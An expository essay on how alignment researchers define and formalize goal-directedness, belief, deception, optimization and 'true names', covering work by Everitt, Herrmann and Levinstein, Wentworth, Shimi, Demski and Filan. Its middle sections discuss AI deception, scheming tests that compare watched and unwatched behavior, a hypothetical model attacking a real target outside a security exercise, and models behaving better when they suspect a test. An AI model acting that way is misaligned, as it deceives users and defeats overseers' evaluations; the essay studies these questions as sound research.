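A mouse that does badly may have a poor nose or may not care about cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that most work on AI mixes up the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

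(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance possible with its capabilities − random performance)

A system that scores 1 makes full use of its abilities, even if they are poor. The mouse that always follows an unreliable smell scores (0.9 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 1, whichever diagram one draws.

To find out what a language model is capable of, Everitt and colleagues split a task into parts and tested each part separately. In one task, the model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, and it can take any number of noisy measurements of each block. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes the same errors and always stacks the two blocks with the highest estimates. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimeters high, so two random ones make a tower of 15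 centimeters on average. If the simulated builder averaged 16.2 centimeters and the model only 15.6, the model would score 0.5, because it gained 0.6 centimeters over random stacking and the simulated builder gained 1.2.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Many took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score, and urging the models to try harder in the prompt helped only somewhat. All of these models are now old. The researchers also left out models that reason at length before answering, because those often invented the environment's replies.

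Calling the shortfall unwillingness assumes that a model which can do each part can also do them together. Coordinating several steps may be a separate ability, and a model that lacked it would look unmotivated on this test. Everitt and colleagues report that the shortfall differs from the general decline in performance on long inputs. This makes difficulty with long inputs a less likely explanation, but doesn't rule out other limits on ability.

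### Four conditions for belief

Some words, such as "belief", seem to describe what goes on inside a system. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask what an internal state of a language model would have to be like to count as a belief. A person's behavior often shows what they believe. If you can choose between getting a dollar if it rains tomorrow and getting a dollar if it snows, your choice shows which you think is more likely. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money. But researchers can read every number inside the model and change those numbers to see what happens.

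Keeping track of what is true may be a good way for a language model to predict text, so whether a model does so is a question about its internals. Herrmann and Levinstein make this argument in reply to skeptics who say that a model can't really know anything because all it does is predict the next word. They say this objection confuses what training rewards with how the model predicts text.

The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that reads a model's internal numbers while the model processes a sentence and predicts whether the model takes the sentence to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for a state that a probe finds, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

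Accuracy requires the state to mostly match the truth on questions the model ought to get right. Earlier researchers had trained probes for accuracy alone, using sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". On one set of common facts, the probes were right more than 80% of the time. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences with "not" in them, this fell to between 40% and 60%, even after they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the new ones. Adding negations to a training set is easy, but a probe might still track properties such as "most Westerners believe this" or "this is easy to verify online", which are much harder to separate from truth.

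Coherence means that the state should obey logic and stay the same when a claim is reworded. A model that strongly believes Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that it isn't, and should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" like "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this even where nobody knows the answer, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, because it must be one or the other. Coherence isn't enough either, since a state that tracks what most Westerners believe can be roughly coherent too.

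Uniformity means that the same kind of state should stand for truth across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works on numbers. Marks and Tegmark found weak evidence against this, as the internal pattern for truth seemed to differ between positive and negative sentences about cities.

Finally, the model has to use the state in deciding what to write. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. A researcher finds the state that seems to encode "umbrellas keep people dry" and shifts it toward false. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was relying on the state. Such tests are still hard to interpret because nobody fully understands how a model combines its beliefs with everything else it computes. For example, a model trying to deceive someone also does better with true beliefs, but it uses them differently.

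Uniformity is the least convincing of these as a condition for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it on practical grounds, because people would struggle to find and use a scattered representation, and they accept that better tools could reveal uniformity where researchers now see none. That is a good reason to want uniformity when building a lie detector. But a model could track the truth differently for each subject and still act on what it had worked out, and it would be odd to deny that it believed anything. Herrmann and Levinstein partly concede this, saying that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation.

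### Behavior or structure

Researchers disagree about whether the definition of goal-directedness should mention a system's internals. On the behavioral view, it should mention only behavior, because people care about goal-directedness in order to know whether a system will be safe and useful, which depends on what it does. Two systems that would act identically in every possible situation should therefore count as equally goal-directed, even if one is a huge lookup table and the other plans ahead. People who hold this view still examine a system's internals as evidence of how it would behave, since nobody can observe it in every situation.

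Critics answer that this doesn't follow. Anger helps us predict whether somebody will throw a punch, but a person can be angry and do nothing, or pretend to be angry. We understand anger much better as an internal state that causes behavior than as a list of things angry people do. The critics say the same about goals. The full AlphaGo system searches through possible games before it moves, while one of its components, a network that evaluates positions, can play well without searching. The two would be hard to tell apart by watching them play, but knowing which one searches helps predict how each will handle unfamiliar positions.

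The critics also doubt that the imaginary lookup table should guide anyone's concepts, because no real system could contain it. They think that in practice, two generally intelligent systems that always acted alike would think in much the same way.

Both behavioral and structural tests have a measurement problem. Any behavior fits some utility function, so a behavioral test needs a rule for which goals to consider. A structural test needs a description of what to look for inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Xu and Rivera, who trained a classifier to recognize goal-directedness from a model's internal activity. Xu and Rivera took their examples from models trained with sparse or dense feedback and assumed that sparse feedback goes with goal-directedness, so the classifier can only be as good as that assumption. MacDermott and colleagues, who defend a behavioral measure,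 grant that reading the internals could reveal which variables a system's goal concerns and whether the goal will survive a change of circumstances, but they chose behavior because methods for reading neural networks were still immature.

For most practical purposes, the two sides disagree less than it seems. The behavioral definition covers everything a system would do, including in situations nobody has created, while a tester sees only a small sample of that behavior. If a system behaves well only during tests, the tester's sample is misleading, but the behavioral definition still holds because it also counts what the system does afterward. Both sides would advise the tester to examine the system's internals. They disagree only about systems that would behave identically in all circumstances, and a safety researcher is unlikely to encounter two such systems.

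### Deception and scheming

Deception combines several of these conditions. Ward and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, define it as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. Suppose that a hotel's booking chatbot tells a customer there is only one room left, when there are really ten. Three facts have to hold for this to be deception:

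- The customer comes to believe the false statement. If the customer ignores it, the chatbot has at most tried to deceive.
- The chatbot doesn't believe it. If its database is out of date, it has made a mistake.
- The customer's false belief is part of the reason for the statement. If the chatbot says this to everyone because a template includes the sentence, and would do so whatever effect it had, the intention is missing.

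Ward and colleagues define belief and intention formally, through choices in a causal model. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would act differently if it had observed that the proposition was false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it acts to bring that outcome about, so that some other policy would suit it just as well if the outcome were guaranteed. To test for intention, an experimenter could tell the chatbot that the customer has already decided to book, and see whether it still mentions the last room.

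This definition of belief doesn't require finding a representation of truth inside the model. A system could meet it but fail Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, for example because its internal representation varies by subject. The choices matter most to someone who wants to protect the customer, while someone building a lie detector needs a representation the detector can read.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) describes "scheming" as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, which requires more than deception. The paper compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe, who had learned some sign language, signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. Admirers took this for a new compound word, but she may have been labeling the water and then the bird. Summerfield and colleagues think research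 on scheming risks the same mistakes, such as relying on striking anecdotes, reading human traits into other systems and working without a clear theory of what is being tested.

The criticism is fair when a study reports one alarming transcript and calls it scheming. But it doesn't show that models never scheme, and it would be a mistake to wait for a complete theory before investigating harmful conduct. Researchers can test the conditions for scheming one at a time. To test whether a model acts "covertly", they can compare its behavior when it thinks someone is watching with its behavior when it thinks nobody is. To test whether it acts "strategically", they can remove the benefit of the behavior and see whether the behavior stops.

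Suppose a model in a security exercise attacks a real target outside the exercise. One innocent explanation is that it mistook the target for part of the exercise. The testers could replay the scenario many times, telling the model that the target is a real person unrelated to the exercise. If the misunderstanding caused the attack, attacks should become rarer. If they don't, that counts against the explanation without ruling it out, because the model may not believe the testers.

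The testers could also ask the model separately whether such an attack would be harmful. If it answers yes but still attacks in the replays, this is some evidence of what Herrmann and Levinstein call accuracy, but not of what they call use, because the model answers correctly when asked but the answer seems to have little influence on what it does during the task. Suppose a second model attacks less often in the same replays, and also remarks more often that it must be in a test. Its better conduct may depend partly on that suspicion. To find out, the testers would have to change whether the model thinks it is in a test while keeping everything else the same.

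## Demanding a definition precise enough to formalize

A definition written in ordinary words can leave gaps that nobody notices, because readers fill them with common sense. Trying to write the definition as a program exposes the gaps, because the programmer has to decide how to fill each one.

John Wentworth illustrates this with a dialogue in the comments on *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), an essay on why some alignment researchers study basic questions about agents. A reader had asked why someone looking for a definition of human values would end up studying world models or abstraction. In Wentworth's reply, a philosopher begins a story about Alice and Bob, who both want an apple, and an alignment researcher interrupts to ask what "wanting" is. They settle for the moment on a definition based on utility functions, in which Alice wants the apple if, all else being equal, she accepts trades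 that get her the apple and refuses trades that lose it. The philosopher thinks there is more to wanting than behavior but lets this pass.

The researcher then tries to code the story in Python and gets stuck on the type signature, which states what kind of input a function takes and what kind of output it returns. Alice's utility function returns a number, but the researcher doesn't know what it should take as input. The philosopher looks up the standard answer, which is variables in Alice's world model, her probabilistic picture of the world. The researcher knows how to update such a model on new evidence, but nothing in the mathematics makes a variable in it refer to a real apple. If the variable doesn't refer to one, Alice may only want certain sensations.

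Suppose that Alice's utility is 1 if she has an apple and 0 if she doesn't, and that she has just bought a wax apple, thinking it was real. The possible inputs give different results:

| Input to the utility function | Utility now | Utility once she learns it is wax |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the world | 0 | 0 |
| What she sees | 1 | 1 |
| What she believes about the world | 1 | 0 |

A robot with the second kind of goal could satisfy it by holding a picture of an apple in front of its camera. With the third kind, the programmer has to decide whether Alice judges a plan by what she believes now or by what she will believe afterward. If she judges it by her later beliefs, she has a reason never to bite into the apple.

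Another reader thought the researcher in the dialogue was being pedantic. The reader argued that the apple only stood for something Alice and Bob both value, so a programmer could represent it as an object with one property, its owner. Alice would get a utility of 1 whenever the owner is Alice. This type signature works for a puzzle about how to divide apples, where nobody is mistaken about who has what, but not for studying whether Alice can be fooled, because her utility function takes the apple's actual owner as input.

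The application therefore determines how far to press the questions. *What Do You Want That Definition For, Anyway?* (2025), a blog essay on designing concepts deliberately, compares a definition to a gear, whose shape depends above all on the gears it has to work with. On this view, a definition "ought to be shaped by what feeds into it and what it feeds into".

Type signatures can also reveal that a question is incomplete. "How goal-directed is this mouse?" specifies only the mouse, but the measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose also takes a goal and a causal model as inputs. Leaving out the model is like asking how far away Paris is without giving a starting point. The mouse that followed an unreliable smell could therefore get two different scores, depending on the model.

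Wentworth regards the detour through world models as part of the task. Someone trying to define force in 1665 could have measured it by how far it stretched a spring, but would have had little reason to trust that measure in new situations. People trust the modern concept largely because force equals mass times acceleration in a huge range of experiments, and they needed a good definition of acceleration before they could state that relationship. Researchers may likewise have to clarify concepts such as "goal" and "world model" together.

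### Narrowing the choice to one formula

Fixing the types still leaves a great many functions to choose from. A researcher can narrow them down as follows:

1. Fix the types, meaning what the function takes and what it returns.
2. List the requirements that the concept should meet, before writing a formula.
3. Look for arguments that single out one formula.
4. Check what freedom is left. Change the formula in ways that the arguments allow, and see whether its verdicts change.

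Wentworth puts the requirements first because there are too many possible formulas to search blindly. He reports spending months manipulating symbols without getting anywhere. One reader replied that aimless calculation builds intuition, just as beginning pianists learn by playing simple patterns for a long time. Wentworth agreed that this helps people see which results are easy to reach, but thought it was rarely enough for hard problems.

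The third and fourth steps come from Wentworth's *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?*, which calls a definition ad hoc if it meets a few sensible requirements that many other formulas would meet equally well. Wentworth credits Adam Shimi with the analogy that the requirements are like a set of equations and the definition is like a solution. If the equations have many solutions, picking one and calling it the answer is misleading.

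Sometimes the concept itself is vague or covers a range of cases. Wentworth argues that the mathematics should then be vague in the same places. An equation can correctly describe a whole sphere, but singling out one circle on it requires a reason for choosing that circle over the others.

An additional requirement can remove the freedom to choose among definitions. Variance, for example, is a standard measure of how spread out a set of numbers is, calculated as the mean of their squared distances from the average. One reader of Wentworth's essay suspected that squaring the distances was ad hoc, since one could just as well take the mean of the distances themselves. Others answered that variance has a special role when adding independent quantities.

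Suppose a gambler wins or loses $1 on each bet, with equal chances. A second gambler breaks even half the time, and otherwise wins or loses $2 with equal chances. Both have an average distance of $1 from zero. But after two bets, the first gambler's average distance is still $1, while the second's is $1.50. The average distance for single bets therefore doesn't determine the average distance for the total. The variances of single bets do determine the variance of the total, because the variances of independent bets add up. The first gambler's goes from 1 to 2 and the second's from 2 to 4. Someone who cares about totals therefore has a reason to use variance that someone who cares only about a single bet may not have.

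### Correlation and mutual information

Wentworth's main example is a fictional story about measuring how much information one variable contains about another. In it, the statistician Karl Pearson suggests the square of his correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two variables follow a straight line. The square is appealing because it is easy to calculate and is the same in both directions. It is 0 when neither variable contains any information about the other, and when it is 1, each variable completely determines the other.

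An engineer at Bell Telephone has to make sure that signals outsiders can see contain no information about secret military messages. The engineer designs the system so that the signals and messages have zero correlation, but the enemy still reads the messages.

A small example shows how this can happen. Let X be a secret order, with −1 for retreat, 0 for stay and 1 for advance, all equally likely. An outsider can observe Y, which equals X squared. The correlation is zero if the covariance is zero, and the covariance is the average of X × Y minus the product of the two averages:

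(−1 + 0 + 1)/3 − 0 × 2/3 = 0

Yet Y shows whether the army will move. If Y is 0, the order is to stay, and if Y is 1, the order is to retreat or advance. Someone guessing the order will be right one time in three without seeing Y, and two times in three after seeing it. Correlation doesn't capture this because it measures only straight-line trends, and here the effects of retreating and advancing cancel out.

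Mutual information doesn't miss it. Before seeing Y, the outsider's uncertainty about X is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. Afterward, the uncertainty is 0 bits in the one-third of cases where Y is 0, and 1 bit in the two-thirds of cases where Y is 1. The average is 0.667 bits, so

mutual information = 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits

In the story, Claude Shannon justifies this measure by imagining that someone has to send X as a message. Mutual information is the average number of bits the sender saves if the recipient already knows Y. Wentworth argues that this fully determines the formula, apart from a couple of approximations. One arises because nobody can send 1.585 bits in a single message. With the codes 0, 10 and 11 for the three orders, a sender needs 1.667 bits on average. The sender can get closer to 1.585 only by encoding many orders together.

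By contrast, many formulas meet Pearson's requirements. Wentworth points out that one could replace each variable by its exponential before taking the squared correlation. This new formula also gives 0 when there is no information and is the same in both directions, and a result of 1 still means that each variable reveals the other. But the two formulas can disagree greatly. Suppose the pair (X, Y) is equally likely to be (0, 0), (1, 2) or (2, 1). Each variable reveals the other completely, but Pearson's formula gives 0.25 and the new one gives less than 0.00001, so both are badly wrong in this case. Pearson's requirements don't determine which formula is right.

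Bell could try to patch the problem by requiring that functions of the variables also be uncorrelated, such as the square of X and the sine of Y. Statisticians have pursued this idea systematically. According to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *Terence's Stuff* (2012), Hirschfeld, Rényi and others used the highest correlation achievable by transforming the two variables. A reader of Wentworth's essay added that if every function of X is uncorrelated with every function of Y, then X and Y have zero mutual information. So with enough patches, Bell would arrive at the same condition as Shannon.

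The two measures would still differ on how much information there is when it isn't zero. In the army example, squaring X makes it identical to Y, so the highest possible correlation reaches its maximum of 1. Mutual information is only 0.918 out of a possible 1.585 bits, because the outsider still can't tell a retreat from an advance. The measures are interchangeable for a security engineer who insists on zero leakage, but someone who wants to know how much has leaked needs Shannon's argument or another like it.

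Mutual information isn't the right measure for every purpose either. Suppose someone has to estimate a whole number from 1 to 10. Learning whether the number is odd or even provides one bit, and so does learning whether it is above 5. With no information, the best guess is 5.5, and the average squared error is 8.25. Knowing whether the number is odd or even reduces the error only to 8, while knowing which half it is in reduces it to 2. Both facts provide the same amount of Shannon information, but the second is far more useful here because squared error penalizes small misses less than large ones.

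Mutual information can also overstate what a real adversary could learn. Cryptographic hash functions scramble a number so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly recover it. If someone hashes a long random number and the number after it, then deletes the originals, the two hashes still have a lot of mutual information, but nobody with a realistic amount of computing power could exploit it. For keeping secrets, this error is safer than that of correlation, which can miss information an adversary could use. But an engineer who insisted on zero mutual information would have to reject most modern encryption, because it relies on problems that are too hard to compute.

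### Definitions that survive optimization pressure

Correlation fails in the Bell story because an enemy is looking for its weak points. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth argues that AI systems will put similar strain on the definitions people give them. This strain is called optimization pressure, which is how hard a search pushes toward a high score on some measure, and so how thoroughly it exploits the measure's flaws.

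The essay repeats a story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails, it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When they switched to total weight, it made nails like lumps of steel. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a proxy for something valuable stops being a good proxy once people start optimizing for it.

Suppose developers have people label an AI's actions as good or bad, then train the AI to do what people label as good. The labelers will make mistakes, so training will favor some actions that only look good. Even if the labels are perfect, the AI may learn a goal that matches them during training but not in new situations. Both flaws may be minor at first and become serious as the AI gets better at pursuing its goal.

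Wentworth calls a mathematical formulation a "true name" if it keeps working under strong optimization pressure. Many people conclude that every measure is an imperfect proxy that will eventually break, but Wentworth thinks mutual information is a counterexample. Wentworth thinks concepts such as optimization, goals, world models, abstraction and counterfactuals also need true names.

People sometimes get by without a true name. Competition and reputation gave buyers good nails long before economists had a mathematical theory of markets, and the one-time pad, a form of encryption, seemed obviously secure long before anyone could prove it. But Wentworth adds that people made disastrous mistakes with both markets and encryption because they didn't know which features were essential. With a powerful AI, they might not notice such a mistake until it was too late.

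Precision isn't enough to make a formula a true name. "Zero correlation" is as exact as "zero mutual information", but the enemy could still read messages that satisfied it. Wentworth's essay originally described true names as sufficiently "precise", but Wentworth changed the word to "robust" after a reader objected. The same reader pointed out that robustness isn't a precise definition of a true name either, and Wentworth agreed that it might be only a sufficient condition. Mathematical rigor is a separate matter. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus using infinitely small quantities that had no rigorous foundation at the time. Wentworth considers these less ad hoc than the rigorous definitions that later replaced them, because they fitted people's intuitions better.

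Mutual information shows that true names are possible, but it is a single success from a field where the task was unusually clear, so it is weak evidence that "goal" or "human values" has one. Some readers doubted that human values do. One described his preferences as the messy product of his genes and experience, inconsistent and easy to manipulate. An AI that did whatever he would endorse in hindsight would have a reason to brainwash him into endorsing it.

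Wentworth replied that things often look messy until somebody understands them, and that what makes a nail valuable is complicated too. Yet competitive markets lead factories to make good nails, and a clean mathematical theory describes how markets work and when they fail. Perhaps a similarly simple mechanism could point an AI toward human values. The analogy is weaker than it looks because a market for nails relies on buyers to judge whether a nail is good, and the reader was worried about an AI that can change the judgment of the person it serves.

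### Secrets that leak in combination

Wentworth claims in an essay that if a device's radio leakage has zero mutual information with its internal signals, no adversary can learn anything about those signals from the leakage. A reader called this "flat out wrong". An adversary may also know how much electricity the device uses, and two clues that are useless separately can reveal a secret together.

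Let A be a bit that an adversary can read from the electricity use and B a bit from the radio leakage. Each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the other. The secret is C = A XOR B, which is 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they are the same:

| A (electricity) | B (radio) | C (secret) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If A is 0, only the first two rows of the table are possible, and C is 0 in one and 1 in the other. The same happens if A is 1, so A has zero mutual information with C, and by the same reasoning so does B. But A and B together determine C, so the pair (A, B) has one bit of mutual information with C, which is all the information in C.

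The one-time pad, Wentworth's example of secure encryption, works this way. The sender combines each bit of the message with a random bit of the key using XOR. Neither the encrypted text nor the key alone reveals anything about the message, but anyone who has both can read the message.

This is an error in applying the definition, and an engineer can detect it by using the definition correctly. That requires calculating the mutual information between the secret and everything the adversary can observe, taken together. It is hard to know everything the adversary can observe. A device might also leak information through its vibrations, for example, and the engineer can't learn from the formula that they should be included.

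Another reader objected that nobody can confirm that two physical signals have exactly zero mutual information. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin three times, and both happen to get heads, heads, tails. From this sample alone, the coins appear to share 0.918 bits of information, although they are independent. More tosses would bring the estimate closer to zero, but no finite number would prove that the true value is zero.

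Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is a problem of generalization, not of approximation. Suppose a score is always within 3 points of an option's true value. The option with the highest score can then be at most 6 points worse than the best option, which happens when its score is 3 points too high and the best option's score is 3 points too low. Optimizing harder can't raise this limit. In the nail factory, by contrast, the number of nails was a reasonable guide to their usefulness only as long as the factory made ordinary nails.

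This calculation is correct, but it assumes the score is close to the true value everywhere. The reader answered that samples can't establish that either. Engineers can get further by using what they know about how the device works, such as by calculating how much lead shielding it takes to weaken the radio signal to a given level. They also have to choose the level carefully, because small leaks can add up. If each reading reveals at most a thousandth of a bit, an adversary needs at least 128,000 readings to learn a random 128-bit key completely. An automated system might collect that many in a day.

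Another commenter distinguished two ways a secure design can fail. The engineer may not know about some interaction between components, or may know about it but overlook a way to exploit it. A good definition deals with the second kind, because a proof of zero mutual information covers every possible method of attack. It helps with the first kind only by suggesting where to look. The commenter concluded that true names are useful for organizing a defense, but not enough for a plan that has to withstand unlimited optimization.

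### Limiting the pressure instead

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), Abram Demski questions whether definitions have to survive strong optimization. Demski says that Wentworth's account of true names isn't exactly wrong but "sounds like magic", and gives quantilizers as a counterexample.

A quantilizer is an AI designed to pick a plan at random from the top-scoring tenth, or another fraction its designers choose, instead of always picking the plan with the highest score. The plans come from a source that people consider fairly safe, such as the plans a human would come up with, and the quantilizer ranks them by a score that may be flawed.

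Suppose that one in 10,000 of the original plans would be catastrophic. In the worst case, the flawed score puts every one of these plans in the top tenth. They would then make up one in 1,000 of the plans there, so the quantilizer's risk is at most ten times the original risk. In general,

risk of catastrophe ≤ original risk / fraction of plans kept

If the designers keep only the top hundredth, the limit rises to one in 100. If they keep only the top ten-thousandth, it rises to 1, and the guarantee is worthless because all the remaining plans could be catastrophic.

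The guarantee does break down under strong optimization, but the formula shows exactly how, and the designers can choose a safe level in advance. They also don't need to define "catastrophe", only to be confident that catastrophes of any kind are rare among the original plans. Demski considers this an advantage because every assumption could be wrong.

A quantilizer can't do much better than the plans it starts with, and if it makes thousands of independent choices, small risks add up. It also needs a good source of plans, which may be hard to find for tasks that no human can do. But quantilizers show that a definition can be useful without being a true name. The part of the argument that the guarantee depends on has to be precise, which in this case means the fraction of plans and the original risk. Demski would prefer to look for descriptions that are robust enough for a particular plan.

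### Shimi's failed measure of goal-directedness

Wentworth's essay on ad-hoc definitions grew out of a disagreement with Adam Shimi, who had tried to make goal-directedness formal. In *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* (2021), Shimi begins with the type of a goal, as a function that takes an environment and returns the set of states the system should reach. For each possible goal, Shimi then calculates four numbers:

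- **Complexity.** The length of the shortest program that describes the goal.
- **Generalization.** How often the system reaches the goal across many environments, with a correction for goals that are easy to reach by acting at random.
- **Efficiency.** How quickly the system reaches the goal compared with the best possible policy.
- **Explainability.** How closely the system's actions match those that a trained agent pursuing the goal would favor.

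Shimi first presented these formulas as a definition of goal-directedness, then rewrote the post to call them "sufficient statistics". A sufficient statistic is a summary that contains everything in the data relevant to some question. For example, to estimate how biased a coin is, the numbers of heads and tails are sufficient, and the order of the tosses adds nothing. Wentworth objected that Shimi had argued only that the four numbers were relevant. To call them sufficient, Shimi would have had to argue that nothing else about the system's behavior could matter.

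The formula for explainability also had a more specific flaw. It takes the value of the best available action, subtracts the value of the action that the system chose, and divides the result by the value of the best action. Suppose the best action is worth 1 and the system chooses one worth 0.5. The error is then

(1 − 0.5)/1 = 0.5

Adding 9 to the value of every action doesn't change which actions are better, or by how much. But the error becomes

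(10 − 9.5)/10 = 0.05

The system now seems to fit the goal ten times better, although neither has changed. Anyone could get a good score by adding a large enough constant. The measure from MacDermott and colleagues avoids this problem because the constant cancels out when their model policies turn utilities into probabilities.

Nothing in the argument favored this formula over one that took a logarithm first or used a different kind of average, so Wentworth wasn't asking Shimi to repair this one formula. The choice was even more plainly open for the thresholds in some of the formulas, such as how much better than random the trained agent had to be. Shimi admitted to having no idea how to set them.

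Shimi at first defended the claim of sufficiency as productive because it gave researchers something concrete to test. Wentworth answered that the four numbers were proxies and would fail under optimization pressure, as proxies do. After a private conversation, Shimi agreed and began looking for arguments that would leave only one possible formula for each property. Shimi's defense still has some merit, because an ad-hoc formula can help researchers notice what they have overlooked, as this one did, as long as nobody mistakes it for the concept.

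### Two traps

Later that year, Shimi drew on this experience in *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*. One trap is to rush from a vague discussion to a formula and then study the formula instead of the concept. Shimi has a background in theoretical computer science, where problems have definite solutions, and describes how discouraging it is when an informal argument fails and leaves nothing behind. Mathematics relieves this discouragement, but people become attached to the formulas they build and stop checking whether those formulas fit the concept.

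Shimi has no complete cure, but suggests several precautions:

- Be suspicious of feeling certain about a formula.
- Imagine that the formula has turned out to be wrong, and look for where it failed. Shimi did this by searching for cases where a measure of goal-directedness gave almost the same result for a goal and its opposite.
- Put off formalizing for a while. Scott Garrabrant keeps ideas deliberately vague until they settle into a final form.
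- Explain the concept without any mathematics, or list examples and non-examples.
- Build several formal models that contradict one another, which makes it hard to settle on one too early.

The other trap is to judge the result by the standards of pure mathematics and assume that serious work needs advanced tools. Shimi finds that most clarifications of concepts in AI alignment use only basic ones. Wentworth's work on abstraction, for example, uses causal diagrams and elementary probability. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how agents can reason when the truth isn't among the hypotheses they can consider, may be an exception because it uses more advanced mathematics. Shimi adds that advanced tools can be valuable later, for working out the consequences of a simple definition.

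Elegance can also mislead. If a simple formula leaves out an important feature of the concept, Shimi would choose a messier one that includes it. Researchers also seldom need the most general version of a result. If an application involves only ordinary three-dimensional space, there is little point in extending the definition to every kind of space mathematicians have studied. Shimi thinks that published work is rarely too general, but that the ideal of generality discourages newcomers, who conclude that they need years of mathematics before they can contribute.

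### At least three uses

To fix ad-hoc definitions, Wentworth proposes formalizing the concept for one application at a time, which makes it easier to see which features are essential. The researcher then checks whether those features still make sense in other applications and tries to unify the results. In a comment on *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, Wentworth warns against starting with one application and putting off the rest indefinitely, and doesn't generally expect a good result from fewer than three applications.

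The uses should also be as different as possible while still seeming to involve the same thing, because similar uses are likely to leave the same problems with a definition unnoticed.

The concept of information shows how each use of a concept helps to define it. Keeping messages secret determines only when the measure should be zero, so it can't decide between mutual information and maximal correlation. Compressing messages determines the amounts, because it measures information in bits saved. A third, quite different use, sending messages over a noisy line, confirms the choice of mutual information. The fastest rate for sending data reliably over such a line is the highest mutual information achievable between its input and output.

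Estimating a number from 1 to 10 doesn't fit this pattern, because a bit about the number's size is worth more than a bit about whether it's odd. That could mean that the definition is wrong, or that usefulness for estimating is a different concept that people also call information. The second explanation is more convincing, since the other three uses agree closely. Researchers don't yet have such agreement on words like "goal-directedness". Shimi's four applications of that word make conflicting demands, and if they continue to conflict, the best result may be several definitions with different names.

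Shimi doesn't recommend this caution about mathematics to everyone. It could do the most harm to researchers from philosophy and the social sciences other than economics, fields where people rarely formalize their ideas or even frown on doing so. These researchers are already suspicious enough of formulas, and Shimi encourages them to build more mathematical models, starting with simple ones.

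## Testing a definition on counterexamples and edge cases

A definition can be wrong because it includes something it shouldn't or excludes something it should include. Daniel Filan, who works on AI safety, found examples of both for a common definition of "optimizer", under which a system is optimizing some quantity if that quantity gets much higher than it would if the system didn't exist or did something random.

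Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* applies this definition to the cap on a bottle of water, an example Abram Demski suggested. Without the cap, the water would evaporate or spill, so the definition implies that the cap is optimizing for the water to stay in the bottle, although it is only a rigid object that somebody designed for that purpose.

*Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, a later post by Filan, shows the opposite error by adapting a thought experiment about moral responsibility. Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so, unaware that a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot him if she had decided not to. She seems responsible even though Bob would have been shot anyway. In Filan's version, a good Go player is thinking hard about how to win, and the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind the player, ready to take over if the player vanishes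 or starts making terrible moves. Without the player, that side would be more likely to win. The definition therefore implies that the player isn't optimizing for a win, which is clearly false.

The cap shows that the condition isn't sufficient, and the Go player shows that it isn't necessary. Adding another condition to the definition can exclude the cap, but it can't include the Go player, because added conditions can only narrow a definition.

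For concepts about agents, a few kinds of case are worth trying on any definition:

- Trivial systems, such as a rock or a bottle cap. A definition that includes them is probably too broad.
- Goals out of reach. If nothing a system does affects the outcome, trying and not trying lead to the same result.
- Unused abilities. A system may know something that never influences what it does.
- Several agents at once. What one of them achieves may depend on another, as with the Go player.

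### What counts as an optimizer

Developers may produce a mesa-optimizer, a system that runs its own search, without realizing it. Filan wanted a definition that would ideally let them detect this from the code before running it.

One way to exclude the cap is to count something as an optimizer only if that is the simplest way to describe it. A cap is easier to describe as a rigid object of a certain shape. Filan is uneasy about this condition, because an imperfect optimizer may also be easy to predict from its code. The condition also doesn't help exclude the human liver, which is complicated. A liver makes a person's bank balance much higher than it would otherwise be, because without one the person would die and stop earning, but it would be absurd to say that the liver is optimizing the bank balance.

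A commenter proposed that an optimizer must sense the state of something, have at least two ways to act on it, and tend to choose the one that increases some quantity. A bottle cap fails this test because it senses nothing. The liver senses the blood but not its owner's bank account, so it doesn't count as an optimizer of the bank account. Bubbles rising through water would pass if one says they have the "option" of moving in another direction, and the commenter was content to leave that case vague.

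*The ground of optimization*, an essay by Alex Flint, classifies whole physical systems as optimizing or not, instead of looking for a part that does the optimizing. An optimizing system tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, despite disturbances along the way.

One of the essay's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by improving an estimate x. At each step, the program calculates

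new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

Starting from 1, the estimate rises to 1.004 and eventually reaches 1.414. If someone overwrites it with 3 while the program is running, the next estimate is 2.916, and later estimates gradually return to 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Edge cases show that the basin is smaller than the essay describes, since the essay includes every number the computer can store. Overwriting the estimate with −1 sends it to −1.414, and overwriting it with 100 makes the numbers grow out of control. These cases don't contradict the definition, which allows basins to have limits.

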